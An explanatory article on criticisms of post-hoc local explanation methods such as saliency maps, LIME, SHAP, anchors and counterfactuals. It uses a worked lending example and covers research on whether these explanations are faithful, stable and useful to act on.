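# Criticisms of local explanation methods: whether they mislead, whether they are stable, and whether anyone can act on them

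## What is a local explanation, and how are the common ones computed?

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave its output for one input, such as why a bank's model turned down an applicant or why an image classifier labeled a photograph a beagle. Most local explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method computes them after training, for a model not designed to be readable. A single prediction from a neural network can involve millions of multiplications, according to Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, and no person can follow them all. The best-known local explanation methods date from 2013 to 2018, and researchers have been criticizing them since about 2016.

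Anyone can read a whole model directly if it is a short decision tree or a points score, and researchers call such a model inherently interpretable. For a more complex model, global methods report average behavior over a whole dataset, for instance how much the model's error grows when an analyst shuffles one feature (one input variable, such as income). A local explanation, by contrast, has to match the model only near one input, and a feature that matters a great deal across the population may not matter at all for a particular person.

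### Who uses them

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms. Of those already using AI, 81% used some explanation method, and 64% used SHAP, which divides a model's output among its features. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) write that local explanations are mainly for customers who want to know why a lender refused them, and global ones are for developers, validators and regulators. They also cite guidance from insurance supervisors that auditors need fuller technical detail than policyholders do.

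Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* with doctors and developers in mind. In their example for doctors, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can compare this list with medical knowledge before acting. For developers, they described a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. This kind of fault is very hard to spot from the predictions alone, but much easier to spot when an explanation lists "patient ID" as an influential feature.

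### A lender with two conditions

One small example can illustrate all the methods. A lender looks at two yes/no features, a stable job ($x_1$) and low debt ($x_2$), and approves an applicant only if both are 1. Each feature is 1 for half of applicants, independently of the other, so the four types of applicant are equally common and the lender approves a quarter of them. The output is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. We will follow two rejected applicants: (0,0), who has neither a stable job nor low debt, and (0,1), who has low debt but no stable job.

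This rule is simple enough to understand without an explanation method, so the reader can check each method's output against it.

### Gradients, saliency maps and integrated gradients

The gradient of a model at an input is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is how fast the output changes as that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, a feature's slope is its weight. A neural network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one input, and the gradient gives the weights of that function.

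Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the derivative of an image classifier's score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel. This takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses to adjust the weights. They then took the absolute value of each derivative, kept the largest value across each pixel's color channels, and drew the result as a heatmap, or saliency map. A small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot.

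A gradient needs a function that varies smoothly, but the lender's rule is defined at only four points. The product $x_1x_2$ agrees with the rule at all four and is also defined between them. Its gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$. For applicant (0,1), the gradient is (1,0), so the output responds to the job and not to the debt. For applicant (0,0), it is (0,0), which gives neither feature any importance, because improving either one alone leaves the product at zero.

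Blank gradients also turn up where a function has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used a one-variable network whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns $x$ no importance, though $x$ is the only thing that moved the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, measures the input against a *baseline*, a reference input $x'$ that stands for the absence of a signal; for images they suggested a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, collects the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance covered:

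$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral. The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property the paper calls completeness. In the one-variable network, with a baseline of 0, $x$ now receives an attribution of 1, the full difference in output.

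The attributions depend heavily on the choice of baseline. If the lender uses an approved applicant, (1,1), as the baseline, applicant (0,0) gets −0.5 for the job and −0.5 for the debt, and applicant (0,1) gets −1 for the job and 0 for the debt. Each pair sums to −1, the drop from approval to rejection. Sundararajan and colleagues advised developers to pick a baseline with an output near zero, which would permit (0,0). With that baseline, both applicants get zero for both features.

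### LIME: sample, weight, fit

LIME builds a simple linear model that approximates the original model near one input. It needs only to be able to get the original model's output for any input, so it works without gradients or access to the model's internals.

It begins by creating variations of the input. For a text it deletes random words, and for an image it grays out random patches of similar pixels. It runs the model on each variation $z$ and records the output $f(z)$. Next it weights each variation by closeness to the original, using $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Last, it fits a linear model $g$ to the weighted outputs by minimizing

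$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $z'$ records which words or patches are present and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the explanation short, in practice a cap on the number of features. The weights of $g$ are the explanation. On a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds with 5,000 variations; one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

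They also applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME attributed its predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion.

For the lender, the variations are the four possible applicants. If $D^2$ is the number of features on which two applicants differ and $\sigma = 1$, the weights for applicant (0,0) are 1 for (0,0) itself, 0.37 for each applicant who differs on one feature, and 0.14 for (1,1). The best-fitting linear model with a constant term has a slope of 0.27 for both the job and the debt. The same calculation for applicant (0,1) gives slopes of 0.73 for the job and 0.27 for the debt.

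These numbers depend on $\sigma$. As $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, they approach the gradients found above, (0,0) and (1,0). When $\sigma$ is very large, every applicant gets the same explanation, (0.5, 0.5), because the fit is no longer local.

### SHAP: dividing the output

SHAP borrows from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payout among players who earned it together, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it with the features as players and the model's output as the payout. Imagine revealing an applicant's features one at a time and noting how the expected output changes at each step. The change depends on the order, so the method averages over all orders. For feature $i$ out of a set $F$:

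$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The sum is over every group $S$ of features that leaves out $i$, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly that group comes before $i$.

SHAP values depend on the *value function* $v(S)$, which gives the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. A trained model usually cannot run with inputs missing, so the unknown features need values. Lundberg and Lee defined $v(S)$ as the average output over cases that share the known values. To make this computable, they suggested treating the features as independent and drawing the unknown ones from the whole population. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes this second version, called interventional, as widely used. The two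 versions agree for the lender because its features are independent. When features are correlated, the versions can give different values of $v(S)$ and therefore different SHAP values.

For the two rejected applicants the value function is:

| Known features | $v$ for (0,0) | $v$ for (0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Job only | 0 | 0 |
| Debt only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

If we know nothing about the applicant, the expected output is the approval rate, 0.25. If we know that the applicant has no stable job, it is 0, because approval is impossible. If we know only that debt is low, approval depends on the job, and the expected output is 0.5.

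With two features there are two orders, each with weight ½. For applicant (0,0):

- Job: ½(0 − 0.25) + ½(0 − 0) = −0.125
- Debt: ½(0 − 0.25) + ½(0 − 0) = −0.125

For applicant (0,1):

- Job: ½(0 − 0.25) + ½(0 − 0.5) = −0.375
- Debt: ½(0.5 − 0.25) + ½(0 − 0) = +0.125

Each pair sums to −0.25, the gap between the applicant's output of 0 and the average of 0.25. Lundberg and Lee call this *local accuracy*. They proved that the Shapley formula is the only way to assign additive scores that satisfies local accuracy and two further conditions: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The theorem assumes a value function has already been chosen, so it does not determine how to fill in missing features. The scores divide up the gap from the average and do not show what would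 get either applicant the loan.

The formula takes a lot of computation because the number of groups doubles with every added feature, and thirty features make more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if the complexity penalty is dropped and the closeness weights are replaced with a particular set that depends only on how many features are present. They built an approximation called Kernel SHAP on this result. By 2024 SHAP and LIME were the two most popular explanation tools by number of users' stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to a count that Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) added to *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* to support their choice of the two.

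All the methods so far are *feature attributions*, which give each feature a number for its contribution. Different methods can give different numbers even when each is computed correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues compared their method, integrated gradients, with the Shapley calculation on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which for yes/no features is the lender's rule. With a baseline of (0,0) and an input of (1,3), integrated gradients credits the whole change to $x_1$, the smaller number, while the Shapley calculation credits half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

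### Anchors

A reader cannot tell from a linear explanation which other inputs it applies to. If LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", a reader may expect "not" to be positive in other reviews, where it usually isn't. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, therefore proposed explaining predictions with if-then rules in *Anchors* (2018). An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, and inputs that satisfy it nearly always get the same output, whatever their other features are. In the film example, the rule is that "not" and "bad" both appear.

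A rule's *precision* is the share of cases satisfying it that get the same output as the original input. Its *coverage* is the share of all cases to which it applies. Ribeiro and colleagues required a precision of at least 0.95. Among rules that are precise enough, the best is the one with the widest coverage.

Trying every possible rule would take too long, so the basic version of the search starts from an empty rule, which applies to everyone, and tests each condition it could add. It estimates the precision of each candidate rule by running the model on random cases that satisfy it, and uses most of the runs on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. It keeps the most precise candidate and repeats until the rule's precision passes the threshold with high confidence.

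For applicant (0,1), the empty rule has a precision of 0.75, since the lender rejects three applicants in four. Adding "low debt" lowers it to 0.5. Adding "no stable job" raises it to 1, and the search stops with a rule that covers half of all applicants. For applicant (0,0), "no stable job" and "high debt" tie, and either is a valid anchor. On real data from the loan website Lending Club, the anchor for one prediction of a bad loan was a credit score of 649 or lower.

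### Counterfactual explanations

Unlike an anchor, which describes what keeps a decision in place, a counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who is refused a bank loan with an income of £30,000 but would have been offered one with an income of £45,000. Part of the appeal was that companies could give such an explanation without revealing the model's inner workings or their trade secrets, and customers could use it without any training.

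To find one, the method keeps the trained model fixed and searches over inputs for an $x'$ that is close to the original $x$ but gets the desired output $y'$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalizes missing the target and the second penalizes distance. The search raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $y'$. Because it can get stuck in a local minimum, it starts from several random points and keeps the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations. For the distance $d$, Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing the absolute change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the population, then adding up the results. This tends to produce counterfactuals that change few features.

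Other distances can produce nonsensical counterfactuals. In one test, a network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, and the search looked for the change that would bring each student to an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search proposed fractional and negative values for race, which the dataset coded as 0 or 1. When race was restricted to those two values, the search proposed raising one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. Scaling each feature by its spread reduced the proposed average to 2.9 and moved most of the change to the exam score. Even a sensible distance doesn't guarantee that the search will find the nearest counterfactual. Günther and colleagues note that practical search methods are heuristic and may return some other point with the desired output.

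The search is trivial for the lender because it approves only type (1,1). Applicant (0,1) would have received the loan with a stable job. Applicant (0,0) would have needed both a stable job and low debt.

### What people ask of an explanation

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. This report uses four terms to describe these aims and the conditions for meeting them more exactly. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. *Stability* is how consistent an explanation stays under small changes to the input, the random seed or the trained model. *Recourse* means changes a person can make to get a better decision from a model. *Contestability* is a person's ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed.

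Critics make three charges against local explanations. The first is that they mislead, because they can misreport the model while looking plausible to readers. The second is that they are unstable and can change when almost nothing else has. The third is that they don't help people act, whether that is an applicant who wants a different decision, a person who wants to challenge one, or a developer who wants to repair the model. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, concluded that relying on the current methods may be worse than not using them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list inaccuracy, instability and misleading interpretations among the limitations that financial supervisors should understand.

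## Do heatmaps over images show what the model used?

A saliency map for a photograph of a bird usually highlights the bird. This is evidence that the classifier relied on the bird only if the map depends on the classifier. A program that traced the outlines in the photograph, with no access to any model, would highlight the bird too.

Plain gradient maps look like speckled noise, so researchers proposed several ways to clean them up. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map. Guided Backpropagation alters the backward pass so that only positive gradients get through, which produces crisp maps. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map.

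### Replacing the model with a random one

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the weights in a trained network's top layer (the one nearest the output) with random numbers and recomputed the map. Then they randomized the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights were left. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large photo classifier. If a method describes the model, its map should change a great deal as the layers are randomized.

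In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it predicted the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. The network could only do this by memorizing the labels, and it did no better than chance on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomized. Guided Backpropagation also still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence when the network had been trained on shuffled labels.

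With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the bird was still visible after several rounds of randomization. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but when the researchers kept the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ shows why the bird stays visible. Its gradient map is $w$, so random weights give white noise. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives $w_i x_i$ for each pixel, and random numbers multiplied by a picture still look like the picture. The effect is strongest for handwritten digits, whose background is zero, which makes the product zero everywhere except on the digit.

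### Why the maps look convincing

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions and involves no training. The two looked strikingly alike. The researchers warned of confirmation bias, because people expect to find the evidence at an object's edges.

They traced part of the resemblance to the architecture of image networks. Consider a network that slides one 3×3 filter $w$ over the image, sets negative results to zero (an operation called ReLU), and adds up the rest. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at a pixel is then

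$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

In a uniform patch of sky, the nine values of $a$ around each pixel are the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of ones and zeros changes, so the gradient changes too. This holds for any filter, including a random one.

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves a stronger result for Guided Backpropagation. In a network with one convolutional layer, random weights and enough filters, the method approximately returns the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain. A filter responds to a patch of the image only if their dot product is positive. The ordinary gradient is a weighted sum of the filters that responded. In a random network, the weights are positive and negative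 equally often, so the filters cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative weights, which leaves a sum of random filters that all point partly in the patch's direction. As their components in other directions average out, the sum comes to point in the same direction as the patch. For filters covering 3×3 pixels in three colors, about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

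The proof assumes random weights, but Nie and colleagues also tested a trained network on a picture of a tabby cat. When they generated maps for other, randomly chosen classes, the gradient map changed greatly, while the Guided Backpropagation map barely changed.

Related methods have the same problem. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed to it. One common version keeps only positive contributions, which amounts to multiplying a chain of matrices with no negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) proved in *When Explanations Lie* that such a chain converges to a rank-1 matrix. A rank-1 matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector, so in a deep network the choice of class hardly affects the pattern on the map.

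Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explained Guided Backpropagation, this version of LRP and two other methods with one theory. All four methods filter out negative terms during the backward pass, which pulls the map towards the input. They view the maps more favourably than Nie and colleagues do, arguing that a map displays the information in the image that the network used for its decision and should not be taken as a score for each pixel. Even if they are right, someone who wants to know why the network chose "tabby" over another class needs a map that differs between the two.

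### Adding a constant that the model cancels out

A map can also change when the model's behavior has not. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a fixed vector $m$ to every input and adjusted the network to compensate. If a first-layer unit computes $w^T x + b$, replacing $b$ with $b - w^T m$ gives

$$w^T(x + m) + b - w^T m = w^T x + b$$

The two networks have the same weights, apart from that constant, and the same output and gradients for every image. Kindermans and colleagues argued that a saliency method should therefore produce the same map for both.

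The test used handwritten digits, white on black. In the first network's encoding, black is 0 and white is 1; in the second's, black is −1 and white is 0. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation necessarily gave identical maps for both networks, because they depend on the weights and on which units are active, and these are the same in both. Guided Backpropagation therefore passes this test, though it fails the randomization test. Gradient × input gave different maps. For example, a white pixel with a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.5 in the first encoding and 0 in the second, while a black pixel with the same gradient goes from 0 to −0.5.

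Integrated gradients failed with a baseline of zero, because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. It passed when the baseline was a uniform image of the darkest value in the data. Kindermans and colleagues then made that version fail too by adding a checkerboard pattern to the images instead of a single number, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps.

Integrated gradients avoids this failure if the baseline moves with the data. Adding the checkerboard to the baseline as well as the image leaves the difference $x - x'$ unchanged, so the map stays the same. The failure therefore comes from the choice of baseline, which is still easy to get wrong. Kindermans and colleagues noted that with images a person can at least look at the result, whereas with audio or text a bad baseline may go unnoticed.

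### Is the randomization test fair?

The 2018 results led some researchers to reject Guided Backpropagation and its relatives. Others then examined the test itself.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected to the choice of test images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. If a random network also responds to the digit, the correct maps for the trained and random networks are alike, and their similarity does not come from a flaw in the method. The task is a confounder because it influences both what the trained model learns and which images the researchers test it on.

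So they built tasks in which the two correct maps should differ. In one, they joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name whichever object belonged to the first of two groups. The trained network was right about 77% of the time. Its Guided Backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso, while those of a random network highlighted both halves. In another, they added shapes to digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Each was 99% accurate, and its maps highlighted what it had been trained to name. The evidence is example maps judged by eye, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that Guided Backpropagation only ever redraws the picture. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) likewise found that the same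 method could perform very differently on another model or task.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replaced the patches that each method rated highest with blurred copies and measured how far the classifier's score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better on this test than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the randomization ranking.

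They blamed the similarity measure in part. Adebayo and colleagues had used, among others, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares matching patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps. It multiplies one factor, which compares the patches' average values, by another:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}$$

The variance (var) is how much the scores vary within a patch, the covariance (cov) is how far the two patches vary together, and $c$ is a constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance near zero, which makes this factor very small. A method that returned random speckle every time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients of deep networks behave much like noise, which improves their score on the test.

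The order of randomization also matters. Randomizing from the top layer down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test, and if a pixel has no effect on those layers' output, no random layer above them can make it relevant. Strong activations also tend to dominate after random weights are applied. By a formula that Binder and colleagues derived, a group of weakly active units has about a 3% chance of outweighing an equally large group whose activations are ten times larger. In networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, randomizing a single layer can leave the outputs highly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should not change much.

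Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing. Gradient-based methods then looked worse, as Binder and colleagues would predict, but the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise seems to account for just part of it. The other version drops the comparison of maps. It randomizes the whole network and measures how much the map's complexity rises:

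$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ the map after randomization, and $\xi$ the entropy of a histogram of the map's values. Under this measure Guided Backpropagation moved ahead of the gradient and SmoothGrad. The repaired tests are not very dependable either. Hedström and colleagues scored each version's reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, and no version scored above 0.74 in any setting.

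None of these critics disputes that an explanation should change when the model does. Binder and colleagues would keep the test as a yes-or-no check but stop using it to rank methods. That check rules out very little. Hedström and colleagues found that all ten methods they tested pass it, because every map changes at least somewhat. The 2018 claim that some popular methods are independent of the model is therefore too strong. The warning about judging maps by eye holds up better, and Yona and Greenfeld's argument adds to it. If the maps for a trained and an untrained network can both correctly highlight the only object in a picture, a map that highlights the object is no evidence of what the network has learned.

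Researchers still use the test routinely. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the original top-down version to a new image model and reports low similarity after randomization. The choice of version can affect the result. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports results for randomizing from the top, from the bottom and one layer at a time, using one image of a bee and one of a fly. Eleven of the twelve correlations with the original map lie between −0.18 and 0.30, while the twelfth, from randomizing a single layer, is 0.92. For classifiers of aerial and satellite scenes, *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses the complexity version together with a test that compares the maps for two different classes. This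 second test bears directly on the weakness that Nie and colleagues found.

### Comparing maps with a known answer

Randomization can show that a heatmap depends on the model, but researchers can check whether the heatmap is right only if they already know what the model used.

In medicine, researchers often test heatmaps against a specialist's markings. Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with outlines of disease drawn by radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but all of them located disease significantly less well than a human benchmark, also set by radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind this benchmark on findings that were small or had complex shapes.

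This is a good reason not to use the maps to find disease. It is weaker evidence that they misrepresent the model, since the outline shows where the disease is and the model may have used something else. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which introduces a new relative of Grad-CAM, argues more generally that annotations are only a proxy, and that a faithful map will score badly if the classifier relies on an object's surroundings. It reports such a case. An unfaithful map can also score well if it happens to highlight the object.

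Artificial tasks like Yona and Greenfeld's avoid the problem, because a network cannot do well on them without using the right object. Researchers can also generate data from a known formula. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) trained a network on 2,000 cases in which the outcome was $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, with $X_2$ averaging 2. The gradient gave $X_2$ a score of about 1 in every case, which is its slope. Gradient × input gave it about 2 on average, which is its contribution measured from zero. Its contribution averages zero if measured from its mean instead. All three values are correct, so even when the formula is known, a researcher has to decide what the map is meant to show before judging whether it is correct.

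The remaining approach, which needs no known answer, is to delete the pixels that a map rates highest and see how quickly the model's score drops, as Binder and colleagues did with their blurred patches. But an image with missing regions is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the score may drop for that reason alone. One group of researchers addressed this by retraining the model on the altered images, and found that several attribution methods performed close to random rankings, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans. According to the same study, the results of deletion tests also depend on how large the deleted regions are, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks the score of the predicted class or the true one.

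## What can Shapley values get wrong even when computed exactly?

SHAP software usually estimates Shapley values from samples, and some criticisms concern the errors in those estimates. Others apply even when the values are exact. Many of these concern the value function $v(S)$, because defining it requires choosing what to assume about the features outside $S$.

### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

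Suppose that in one town everyone with a stable job has low debt, and nobody else does. The two features, each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, are then always equal, and each is 1 for half of applicants. One lender's model, $f$, uses only the job, and another's, $g$, uses only the debt. The two models make the same decision about every real applicant, and both approve an applicant with a stable job and low debt, (1,1).

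In the interventional version, which draws unknown features from the whole population, learning about the job raises the expected output of $f$ from 0.5 to 1, and learning about the debt changes nothing. The conditional version, which is Lundberg and Lee's original definition, averages only over applicants who share the known values. In this town low debt implies a stable job, so learning about the debt also raises the expected output to 1. Whichever feature comes first gets the whole 0.5, and averaging over the two orders gives each 0.25.

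| Model | Interventional values (job, debt) | Conditional values (job, debt) |
|---|---|---|
| $f$, reads only the job | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| $g$, reads only the debt | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

All four pairs are correct Shapley values, but the interventional values differ between two models that give the same output on every real case. The conditional values assign credit to a feature that the model never uses.

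### The case against conditional values

People often justify SHAP by citing the proof that the Shapley formula is unique. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) replied in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this proof settles little, because the many value functions already in use give very different results. The properties that single out the formula are also defined in terms of $v$, not the model. One of them, Dummy, gives zero to a player who never changes the payout. In the town, knowing the debt changes the conditional $v$, so Dummy does not rule out a nonzero score for debt even though $f$ ignores it.

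The same effect appears in real data. A linear model of disease progression, built from the records of 442 diabetes patients, used only three of the ten available features, but the conditional values also gave credit to the other seven. Continuous features cause another problem when the training data stand in for the true distribution. If a patient shares no exact feature value with anyone else in the data, any one feature identifies the patient and fixes the expected output, so all features get equal scores whatever the model computes. Averaging over patients with similar values helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

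Sundararajan and Najmi also found a gap in Lundberg and Lee's version of the uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee left out the usual symmetry condition, which requires equal scores for interchangeable features, because they thought their other conditions implied it. But scoring features by revealing them in one fixed order also meets those other conditions. For the original lender, job and debt are independent and approval requires both. If the job is always revealed first, applicant (1,1) gets 0.25 for the job and 0.5 for the debt, whereas the Shapley value is 0.375 for each.

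Their own proposal, Baseline Shapley, replaces missing features with the values from one chosen baseline input. They proved that it is the only method that satisfies five conditions, not counting some technical ones. If one of those conditions is replaced with another, integrated gradients becomes the only method that qualifies. A uniqueness proof therefore can't determine which of the two methods to use, and both still require someone to pick the baseline.

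Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, rejected conditional values on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, however jobs, debts and repayment affect one another in the world. To measure the effect of one input, an analyst should therefore set it by hand and leave the others with their usual distribution, as interventional values do. If the analyst instead only observes that an applicant has low debt, that is also evidence about the applicant's job in the town. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the interventional version, which Lundberg and Lee had meant only as an approximation, was the right definition, and that researchers who were trying to make SHAP more faithful to the conditional version were making it worse.

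They supported this with experiments on linear models, where they took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the average. The interventional values came much closer to this than the conditional ones. That result was almost inevitable because the same formula gives the interventional value for a linear model, so the causal argument is stronger evidence than the experiments.

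### The case against interventional values

Interventional values have a cost that is easy to see in the town. Computing them means running the model on applicants with a stable job and high debt, and nobody like that exists. Let $a$ be a model's output for (1,0) and $b$ its output for (0,1), and suppose that it is right about the two real types, with outputs of 1 for (1,1) and 0 for (0,0). If the missing values come from real applicants, the interventional values for applicant (1,1) are

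$$\phi_{\text{job}} = 0.25 + \frac{a-b}{4}, \qquad \phi_{\text{debt}} = 0.25 - \frac{a-b}{4}$$

So the division of credit depends entirely on the model's outputs for applicants unlike any in its training data, and training did not constrain those outputs.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) raises the general objection that Shapley values can depend on a model's output for impossible inputs. In one example, a model's third input is the product of the first two, so filling in the third independently almost always produces a case that cannot occur. A dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real people but appears unbiased on the artificial cases that SHAP generates.

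They called the choice a "catch-22" because conditional values have problems of their own. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ sets of known features, each with its own conditional distribution to estimate. The scores also depend on which features the analyst includes. Suppose the original lender's file records debt in two columns that always agree. For applicant (0,1), who has low debt but no stable job, adding the second column changes the job's conditional value from −0.375 to −0.417. Debt had a value of +0.125, and now each debt column has +0.083. Together the debt columns have 0.167, though every decision is the same. Kumar and colleagues pointed out that if one of two such columns were a protected characteristic and the other a perfect stand-in for it, two fairness audits of the same model could produce different numbers.

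One proposed remedy uses causal knowledge to reveal causes before their effects, so that a redundant copy of a feature gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues saw a limitation in this remedy too, because the scores then depend on how much the analyst knows about what causes what.

They also raised an objection that applies even when features are independent. If a model multiplies its features together and each feature averages zero, all the features get the same Shapley value, however large or small their own values are. For two features with values of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. This makes some sense, because setting either feature to its average would bring the output to zero. But the scores don't show that one value is a hundred times the other.

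### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argued that neither interventional nor conditional Shapley values are right in general. Interventional values are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses, while conditional values are true to the data because they spread credit over features that carry the same information.

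For the first kind of use, they trained a model to predict default on loans from Lending Club. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to the population average one at a time, up to ten. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. As with Janzing and colleagues' experiments, the test favors interventional values, because the model was a logistic regression. Its log odds are linear, so a feature's interventional value is exactly the change in log odds from setting that feature to its average. Still, the test is fair for the purposes of a refused applicant, who wants to know about this lender's model.

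Their other case was a search for genes that affect how a cancer responds to drugs. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso regression, which tends to put weight on one gene in a correlated group and none on the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. But interventional values did about as well after the researchers switched to an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while a key step in computing the conditional values took six hours.

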